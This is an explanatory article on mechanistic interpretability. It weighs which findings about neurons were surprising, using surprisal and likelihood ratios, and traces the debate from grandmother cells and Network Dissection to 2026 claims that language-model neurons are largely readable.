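# Which interpretability discoveries were surprising and which confirmed what was expected

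## What is inside a network, and what makes a finding surprising

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. It is needed because of how these networks are made. Developers design a training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do.

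Researchers have looked inside image classifiers, game-playing networks and language models and reported many findings, some of which struck people as astonishing and others as obvious. Both reactions depend on what a reasonable person could have expected beforehand. That is hard to establish because, for most of these findings, nobody wrote down what they expected.

### A layer in numbers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and turns it into another list h:

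h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training determines the values in W and b. Each row of W, with its offset, belongs to one neuron, a unit that outputs a single number called its activation on the given input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector. Language models also contain other kinds of components, but this one is enough to explain the vocabulary.

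Suppose a layer of two neurons receives the brightness of two neighbouring points in a photograph, left and right. The rows of W are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the offsets are zero. If the left point has brightness 5 and the right point 2, then Wx = (3, −3), and ReLU leaves h = (3, 0). If the two brightnesses are swapped, h becomes (0, 3). The first neuron is active when the left point is brighter, and the second when the right point is.

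A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. The feature "left is brighter" is represented by a single neuron. The strength of the edge between the two points depends on both neurons, because it is the sum of their activations, which is 3 whichever side is brighter. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's activations, calculated with a dot product. Edge strength lies along the direction (1, 1), since 1×3 + 1×0 = 3. The direction (1, −1) distinguishes which side is brighter, since it gives 3 for one patch and −3 for its mirror image. A single neuron is also a direction, (1, 0) or (0, 1). Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treated features as directions in *Zoom In*, an OpenAI essay that established much of this vocabulary, and noted that these directions are often individual neurons.

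The directions in a toy layer are clear from its weights, but researchers have to search for them in a trained network. The formal definitions in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) assume the directions have already been found. One common tool for finding them is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Given a few thousand patches labelled "edge" or "no edge", a probe on the toy layer would learn weights close to (1, 1) and a threshold.

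However, a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. For example, a neuron in the next layer might compute y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is active only when the two brightnesses differ by more than 1. A causal intervention changes an activation and observes how the output changes. When h = (3, 0), setting h₁ to zero lowers y from 2 to 0, so h₁ affects the output. But replacing (3, 0) with (0, 3) changes the reading of a probe for "which side is brighter" from 3 to −3, while y stays at 2. A probe can read which side is brighter perfectly from this layer, but that information doesn't affect y. Sharkey and colleagues list this gap between correlation and cause among the field's open problems.

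Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes cases where researchers had strong evidence that a concept was located in one part of a language model, but could still alter the model's knowledge of it by changing another part.

The three neurons and the weights between them form a circuit, a set of connected network parts that performs an identifiable computation. This one tests whether a brightness difference exceeds 1. Olah and colleagues traced much larger circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One includes a car-detecting neuron whose weights make it respond more strongly to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top.

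### Surprisal and evidence

The surprisal of a result is −log₂ p, where p is the probability someone assigned to it beforehand. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, a one-in-a-thousand event has about 10 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits.

The likelihood ratio instead measures how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. The philosopher Ian Hacking coined the term "law of likelihood" for the principle that this ratio measures the strength of the evidence. The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* explains that this principle fits Bayes's rule, by which the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio.

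The two quantities come apart easily. Suppose hypothesis A is that a network uses a certain direction to represent a certain property, and B is that it does not. A researcher gives A a prior probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, then intervenes on the direction. Under A the output should change in the expected way with probability 0.95, under B with probability 0.05. The output does change. Beforehand, that result had probability

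0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86,

so it carries only about 0.22 bits of surprisal. Yet the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds on A go from 9 to 1 up to 171 to 1, and its probability from 0.9 to about 0.994. Nobody would call the result a shock, but the remaining doubt has shrunk from one chance in ten to one in 172. Had the output failed to change, A would have dropped to about 0.32, so the hypothesis ran a real risk in the experiment.

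The same result reaches other readers differently:

| Reader | Prior for A | Probability of the result | Surprisal (bits) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 19 | 0.994 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Sceptic | 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.84 | 19 | 0.68 |

Surprisal varies about thirteenfold down the table, but the likelihood ratio stays the same. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the finding was surprising, because they started with different priors.

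A result can also be very surprising yet provide no evidence. If A and B each give it one chance in a thousand, it carries 10 bits of surprisal, but the likelihood ratio is 1 and no belief changes. *Novelty or Surprise?* takes such a case from Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, whose *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2009) instead defines surprise as the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after the data, however rare the data were. Their standard illustration, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells, is a television screen full of static. Any particular pattern of dots is extremely improbable, but after the first moment the viewer learns nothing from a new one. Their measure tracks learning better than surprisal does, but it also depends on the reader. In the table, it is about 0.12 bits for the believer and 1.4 for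 the sceptic.

An extremely surprising result can also mean that something went wrong in the measurement. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed a telepathy experiment in which a Mrs Stewart repeatedly had to name one of five cards. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts, compared with the 7,420 expected by chance. *Miracles and why not to believe them* calculates that her score lies 25.8 standard deviations from chance and has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹ under pure guessing, or roughly 460 bits of surprisal. The result ruled out chance, but Jaynes still did not believe in telepathy, because deception and error had been more plausible to begin with and explained the data just as well.

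The same arithmetic applies to a bug in someone's code. Suppose the prior probability of a bug is 2 per cent, and a given strange result would appear 30 per cent of the time with a bug and 0.1 per cent of the time without one. Seeing that result carries about 7 bits of surprise and raises the probability of a bug to 86 per cent. Practitioners already reason this way. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) observed in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn detectors for edges and colour blobs in their first layer. The pattern is so common that anything else makes researchers suspect a software bug or badly chosen training settings.

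### Four baselines

Calculating the surprisal of an interpretability finding requires a probability. That probability can come from any of four sources, or baselines, which often give different values.

Existing mathematics can give people a reason to expect a finding. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Olah and colleagues used this fact to explain how a network might keep track of more features than it has neurons. Anyone who knew the geometry could have given that possibility some weight in advance, though how much is debatable, because the theorem doesn't establish whether training will use the extra directions.

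Another useful comparison is with an untrained network that has the same architecture but random weights. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so a probe may recover a lot of information from a network that has learned nothing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a clear example in a network that proposes drug molecules. Linear probes on the trained network's activations predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586, while probes on the untrained network scored 0.581 on the same 32,054 molecules. The untrained network did slightly better on molecular size and weight. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training clearly had an effect that these probes did not detect.

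But some kinds of readable features do need training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran the same feature-finding procedure on three language models and on randomly initialised copies of them. None of the 175 candidate features passed the discovery threshold in two of the random copies, and 11 passed in the third. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons a routine statistical test.

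Authors most readily cite earlier literature as the baseline for judging how surprising a finding is. *Curve Detectors*, a long and careful study of neurons that respond to curves, notes that hints of these neurons had been in print since 2013, in figures by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. Their existence was therefore not very surprising by the time of the study.

Recorded forecasts are the best baseline for judging surprise, but also the rarest. One example is *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), which compares image networks with brain scans of the primary visual cortex. The team recorded each prediction and its threshold before running the analysis that would test it. Of the 33 predictions evaluated in the first version, 6 failed, as did 18 of the 55 in the follow-up analyses. One prediction required a rank correlation of at least 0.6, but the measured value was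 0.27. The predictions were pass-or-fail and had no probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate the surprisal of any single result. But the team was wrong more than a quarter of the time about analyses it had designed itself, which is a reason to be cautious about expectations reconstructed years later, when hindsight may have distorted them.

How surprising the first-layer edge detectors are depends on the baseline. They were hardly surprising given the literature of 2014, but they are very surprising compared with an untrained network, because random weights do not form tidy edge filters. Yosinski and colleagues measured what learned layers contribute by fixing the first few layers of an eight-layer image classifier at random values and training the rest. Accuracy fell quickly with one and then two random layers, and was close to chance with three or more.

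That drop would have badly surprised a forecaster who knew only a 2009 paper by Kevin Jarrett and colleagues, which found that random filters, combined with suitable fixed operations, worked almost as well as learned ones. Jarrett's networks were small and used a small dataset, so a forecaster who considered depth and scale might have been less surprised. Yosinski and colleagues also warn that better tuning might improve the results for random layers in their own networks, since training failed to converge at all with three random layers.

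### Why expect anything readable at all

People judge each finding against a more general expectation about whether the inside of a trained network should be understandable at all.

Like a neural network, a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 is a long chain of simple numerical steps, but its designers built it so that the output shows no usable relation to the input, and nobody expects to find a component for "cat" halfway through. The weights of a network trained on photographs or text, by contrast, come from data about a world with many regularities: objects have edges, wheels occur under cars, and sentences have subjects.

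*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the argument more exact by defining structure as compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting point can reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. The natural world has structure in this sense, and training data inherit it because they are samples of the world. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have captured some of that structure, since there is no other way to get unseen cases right. This fits the behaviour of networks trained on randomised data, which may memorise their examples but never learn to generalise.

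A regularity can be real and compress the data well without matching any human concept, so this does not yet show that the structure is *readable*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of generalising networks. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and consider it a precondition for interpretability.

Many people expected networks to be inscrutable "black boxes", a view that Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes as the conventional wisdom of several decades. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company with an interpretability team, so he has some stake in contrasting this view with what researchers later found. But serious researchers did defend the pessimistic view in print. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made probably the best case for it in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, and they also started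 from compressibility.

Lillicrap and Kording argued that recognising objects is more like playing Go than noughts and crosses. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable noughts and crosses, but nobody has found a comparably short recipe for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information. An adult knows that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones in it, and none of this follows from anything simpler. A network that performs like a human must store thousands of such facts. Known methods could not readily shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not interpret even the shrunken versions. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that it is better to study the learning rules, which fit on a few pages, than the trained network. They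 allowed that someone might one day find a compact intermediate language for describing trained networks.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The world contains both regularities and a huge number of arbitrary details, and a network trained on it should learn both. We can expect to find parts we understand, such as edge detectors and wheel detectors, and still doubt that any short description could capture the whole network. Most of the field's best-known findings are about parts. They are evidence against a strict black-box view, but they barely affect Lillicrap and Kording's main claim, which is about the whole network.

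The field also had no single expectation for a finding to overturn. According to Olah and colleagues, many researchers in 2020 took the existence of meaningful neurons as an almost trivial fact, while many others were deeply sceptical and thought that earlier examples had been misread. Olah's team recalled that they had "expected to find something quite messy" when they began tracing circuits, but they published this recollection alongside the result, so it deserves less weight than a forecast recorded beforehand.

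The structured-world argument makes it likely that a network's features will reflect structure in the world, but it doesn't let us predict which features a network will have, or whether each will have its own neuron. Olah and colleagues wrote that curve detectors are the sort of feature one might guess in advance, but they had not anticipated high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. These neurons seem to help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background, and they looked simple and natural once explained.

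## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Neuroscientists were arguing about whether each concept has its own brain cell long before anyone could look inside a large artificial network, and researchers who later studied trained networks could take their expectations from either side. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, surprise people who expect one concept per neuron, while people who expect every concept to involve many neurons have more reason to be surprised by monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one thing.

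### Grandmother cells and shared cells

The extreme form of the one-concept view is the "grandmother cell", a cell that responds to one's grandmother and nothing else. The name comes from a comic story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students around 1969. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, studying epilepsy patients, found a cell close to this description. It responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else they showed.

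*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would fire only for the colour red and another only for a dog snout. Some neurons in the models Anthropic had studied did match a single feature, but this seemed rare in large language models.

Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart set out the opposite expectation in a classic 1986 chapter. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. The main benefit is generalisation. Similar concepts have similar patterns, so learning something about chimpanzees automatically changes the network's predictions about gorillas. This gives related things a much stronger reason to share a neuron than unrelated things such as cats and cars.

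Neuroscience later provided another argument for mixing. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many cells responded to combinations of conditions, such as a certain object in a certain kind of task, rather than to a single object or task. Rigotti's team argued that this "mixed selectivity" is useful because it lets a simple readout extract many different answers from the same population of cells.

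In hindsight, published work on brains and small models gave anyone who knew it in 2013 good grounds to expect mixed neurons in artificial networks. But nobody seems to have written down a prediction of what share of neurons in a large network would be mixed.

### Why a neuron might mean nothing in particular

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that single neurons mean anything. Take a layer without a ReLU, so that its output is just h = Wx, and let the next layer compute Vh. Now choose any rotation Q, which turns all the activation vectors together and preserves their lengths and angles. Replace W with QW and V with VQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. The next layer then computes

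VQᵀQWx = VWx,

exactly as before. The network gives the same output for every input, but the neurons in the middle now have completely different activations.

Suppose one neuron measures how much cat is in a picture and a second measures how much car. A cat gives the activations (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1). If we rotate these activations by 45 degrees, the cat gives (0.71, −0.71) and the car gives (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now responds equally to cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic. The next layer can still recover the amount of cat exactly, by taking a dot product with (0.71, −0.71). The two versions of the network make the same predictions, so they have the same loss (the error that training is designed to reduce), and the loss doesn't favor the version with one concept per neuron.

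*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this argument to explain polysemantic neurons in general. Its example, neuron 1929 in the second-to-last layer of the image classifier ResNet50, responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

But real layers do have a nonlinearity, and it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose a picture of two cats gives the vector (2, 0), and a picture of a cat and a car gives (1, 1). ReLU leaves both vectors unchanged in the original layer. In the rotated layer they become (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 0), and ReLU turns both into (1.41, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for both pictures. Reordering the neurons or multiplying each by a positive number still makes no real difference to a ReLU network, because changing the next layer's weights can compensate, but rotating them usually does.

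The mathematics gives neurons some special status, which could have been predicted before examining any network, but it doesn't establish that each neuron will match a human concept. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars can lose information, but the loss may matter little if the two seldom appear together. The theory of superposition starts from this possibility. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* also notes that the smoother nonlinearities in language models only partly encourage a network to concentrate meaning in single neurons.

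### Neurons against random directions

Christian Szegedy and colleagues tested this in 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper now better known for the discovery that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. They found the images that most activated a given neuron and looked for a common theme, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. The themes for random directions looked as convincing as those for neurons, with both handwritten digits and photographs. The researchers concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than individual neurons, carries the meaning.

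They presented this comparison as rows of pictures, without a score. That is a weakness, because people are good at seeing a theme in eight similar pictures. The images at the far end of any direction also have similar activations along it, so some resemblance is likely.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues counted concept detectors instead of judging neurons by eye. They used images in which people had labelled the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials and colours. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the regions where it was active overlapped enough with the regions labelled with that concept. The team then compared two hypotheses. The first was that most directions in the layer are readable, and neurons are readable only because they are directions too. The second was that training aligns concepts with individual neurons. The team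 called the first the default assumption, citing Szegedy's result as the reason.

The test applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotated layer contains the same information, because the rotation can be reversed, but it had detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less. If all directions were equally readable, the number should have stayed about the same, so this is strong evidence that training gives neurons a special role. The result also contradicted a published expectation, which most interpretability findings do not.

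*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The most important components explained the network's behaviour more completely than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. Training may still make neurons easier to interpret than random directions, even if carefully chosen directions do better.

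### The evidence for mixed neurons

The 2020 disagreement over whether neurons are meaningful mattered in practice. *Curve Detectors* explained that if every neuron were meaningful and their connections formed meaningful circuits, researchers might be able to reverse-engineer a network completely.

Olah and colleagues argued for much of that picture in *Zoom In*, but they also published the two best-known pieces of evidence against its simplest version. One was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other was a circuit in the same model, in which one layer had a neuron that detected cars, but in the next layer the car feature appeared to be spread over a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs.

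The circuit was more troubling than a cat-and-car neuron alone, which might simply have failed to separate two things. In the circuit, the network had already separated cars from everything else and then seemed to mix them up again. Olah's team thought the network had stored the car feature where it would do little harm and later neurons could recover it. If that were right, the particular mixture in a neuron would be close to arbitrary, and studying neurons one at a time would reveal little.

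The problem looked worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure the problem across a whole model in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activations and asked it for a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explanations for more than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority of neurons had no explanation that captured their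 behaviour. That version of GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, so 1,000 is about a third of one per cent.

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and co-wrote *Zoom In*, gives a higher figure. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he writes that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. The essay also cites a human rating in *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

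Those numbers depend on both the neuron and the method. A neuron gets a low score if it is an arbitrary mixture, but also if GPT-4 misses what the passages have in common or predicts badly from a good explanation. Bricken's median comes from a tiny model, and larger ones may not be similar. Still, the two efforts agreed, and both results were far from what anyone looking for grandmother cells would have hoped.

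Bricken's team also had a theoretical reason to think that mixed neurons would persist. The team had tried to eliminate them by changing the network's design, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. They initially thought this might work but make the network perform much worse. Instead, the neurons stayed mixed, for a reason that can be shown with a small calculation.

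Imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The input always has exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, each equally common, and each feature determines a different next word. The model's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right with certainty, for a loss of 0, but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. The average loss is

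¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The mixed neuron does better in this example, so training on next-word prediction favors a neuron that covers two things badly over one that covers a single thing well, even when the two have nothing in common. Someone could have made this simple argument decades earlier. The example is extreme, since real models have many neurons active at once and can combine them, but it shows that some mixing is predictable from the training objective.

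By 2026 few people expected the individual neurons of a language model to be readable. In the January paper *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) treated "widespread polysemanticity" as the basic obstacle and built a system of AI agents to separate a neuron's different meanings. In July *Understanding Large Language Models* stated that many neurons do not correspond directly to concepts people understand. These publications are the best available record of what the field expected just before October.

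### A second look at the famous examples

Cammarata now thinks that people, including himself, misread the famous examples. In the essay, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, he argues that the neurons of modern networks are mostly readable as they are. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and has an interest in good news about the field, but he is also withdrawing evidence that he helped publish.

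On Cammarata's new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay. Cammarata writes that in the car circuit, nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from the dog neurons. Without that step, the dog neurons aren't storing the feature, and he attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation. He says it is the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published since. InceptionV1 is publicly available, so others can check the connections.

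New training runs provide stronger evidence than the reinterpretation of two old examples. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons in the new version are easy to interpret. When he retrained the original architecture, the deep layers were still messy, so better tools for looking at neurons can't fully explain the difference.

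He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The results bear on superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. If a shortage of neurons causes arbitrary mixing, the smallest networks should have the strangest mixtures. Cammarata found instead that their neurons were less specific. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

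Earlier work had hinted that architecture affects how readable neurons are. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes SoLU, a nonlinearity that multiplies each activation by its softmax weight within the layer, so that strong neurons suppress weak ones. Researchers could describe neurons in the early layers of SoLU language models quite accurately, but their descriptions got worse in later layers. A forecaster who knew this might have expected a redesigned InceptionV1 to be somewhat more readable, but would have needed unusual confidence to predict that its last layer would go from almost unreadable to almost completely readable.

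The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata's team audited Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can output large negative or large positive numbers, and the two extremes can have different roles, so the team treated them as separate "poles". They estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main role, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

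Cammarata attributes the offshoots to a process he calls recursive generalization, rather than to arbitrary packing. In this process, a neuron starts by detecting one thing during training and comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers, but following it through training would show how one led to the other.

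A neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated things. On closer inspection, it often activated when the next word would be "boat", which the team's tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. The neuron activated more weakly on sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period.

Whether that neuron has one job depends on the auditor's criteria. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages vary with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and says he kept a rough number partly because early readers wanted one. The 90 per cent is therefore not comparable with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, which came from a different model and required an explanation to predict activations numerically. Neurons may well be more readable in newer models, but the two figures don't show by how much.

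A more basic worry is that a determined reader can connect almost any two things. Cats and cars share a V shape, and a reader could presumably find a link between lipstick and wild boars. If any link counted, the idea of recursive generalization would be hard to refute. A test could mix pairs of triggers from the same neuron with pairs from two different neurons, and ask people who don't know which is which to look for a connection. If they find one equally often in both groups, the connections are weak evidence for the idea. Training histories like that of the "iy" neuron are better evidence, because they show the order in which the neuron's functions appeared.

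Conversely, some neurons that look polysemantic could represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. One commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics looking at a direction that tracks entropy. The inputs that activate it would seem unrelated to that researcher, although the direction represents one precise concept.

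### Measuring what neurons do

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), relied more on measurements than on examples. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's neurons are divided into many groups, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token, or piece of text.

They first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. This removed 92.2 per cent of the activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

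A rough calculation suggests that concentration of this kind is a property of the neurons and would not appear along arbitrary axes. After a random rotation, the 4,096 activations would approximately follow a bell curve, and the strongest 320 would account for only about 38 per cent of the vector's squared length, so deleting the rest would remove most of the signal. Squared length is not the same as loss, however, so confirming this would require running the experiment on a rotated layer.

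Next, to find out how many different things each neuron does, the team traced which earlier parts of the network activate it and which later parts use its output. They then grouped activations that work in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more effect than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the team checked what the descriptions could predict:

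| Test of a neuron's description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description | Recovers 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be recovered |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus |

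The first test is fairly easy. Random text rarely resembles the text that activates a particular neuron, so even a vague description such as "something about ships" could do well. The replacement test is much harder, since the predicted values have to work inside the network token by token, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range, where their descriptions are also most accurate.

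When analysing what neurons compute, the team included random directions as baselines, which was the main comparison in the 2013 and 2017 studies. But the main figures for sparsity and prediction cover only neurons. They show that neurons can be described, but not how much better neurons are than other directions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view by studying what each neuron adds to the model's output. Earlier work had mostly looked at the inputs that activate a neuron. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is highly polysemantic, but in both cases it contributes the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated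 concepts at once in no more than about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

This is a weaker claim than saying that 99 per cent of neurons are monosemantic. A neuron could contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another, without ever adding both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. Individual facts are still distributed across neurons, much as the 1986 chapter would suggest, even if each neuron is readable.

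### How much this helps

Critics had responded to Cammarata's essay before the measurements came out. *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of the MIT Technology Review story, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

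Tigges and colleagues have partly answered the objection that it was a hunch. Their results don't answer the other objections, because a network with readable neurons can still be far too complicated to understand, just as someone can know what every word in a legal code means without knowing what the law requires. Hilton's percentage is hard to verify because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand, but his point doesn't depend on the exact figure. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

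*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep for each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9 per cent, the figure from the Goodfire paper. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token, and six had a mixture-of-experts design.

The share of neurons a model needed fell with size in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3 it went from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed went up about twentyfold:

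| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Explaining a single token in the largest Gemma model would mean accounting for 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect label. Many of these neurons may do similar things, and explaining one particular behaviour could require far fewer. Still, the trend is towards larger models being harder to follow.

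inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons enter the count. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together does better and needs 12 per cent. That is still sparse, and much sparser than the dense Gemma models.

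The router could account for part of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models. A neuron that receives only the tokens its router selects will look selective even if it would respond to any token. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The check has not yet covered the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

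It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the strongest commercial models, whose designs are secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the work should transfer. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone is unlikely to be an obstacle.

### Mixed neurons or clean ones

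Mixed neurons should not have surprised anyone who had read the 1986 chapter or Rigotti's work on monkeys. Researchers had also seen them in artificial networks before 2020. Tigges and colleagues trace the observation to a 2016 paper by Anh Nguyen and colleagues. Mixed neurons were surprising only compared with the ideal of one concept per neuron. Few people predicted that ideal; it was more of a hope, because it would have made the work much easier.

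Clean neurons were the less expected finding. Before 2017, the default view in published work was that neurons are no more readable than random directions, and Bau's rotation experiment overturned it. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had been surprised by how approachable networks were at the level of single neurons, including some that had looked inscrutable at first. Low scores in 2023 then lowered expectations for language models, but the 2026 audits contradicted those expectations. Linsefors (2026) also disputes the earlier pessimism on theoretical grounds, arguing in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that packing extra features into these neurons would create too much interference. Linsefors expects such packing only in the vector that carries information between layers. The post appeared after the Goodfire results, so it can't count as a prediction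 of them.

One part of the 2020 evidence did go beyond the older theories. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart explained why chimpanzees and gorillas would share units, and their account fits a neuron that responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself" well. They gave no reason for a network to represent cars in neurons that also respond to dogs. This arbitrary mixing was the most surprising thing about polysemantic neurons, and the evidence for it came from very few worked-out cases, of which the car circuit was the most famous. Cammarata now says this part of the evidence was a mistake.

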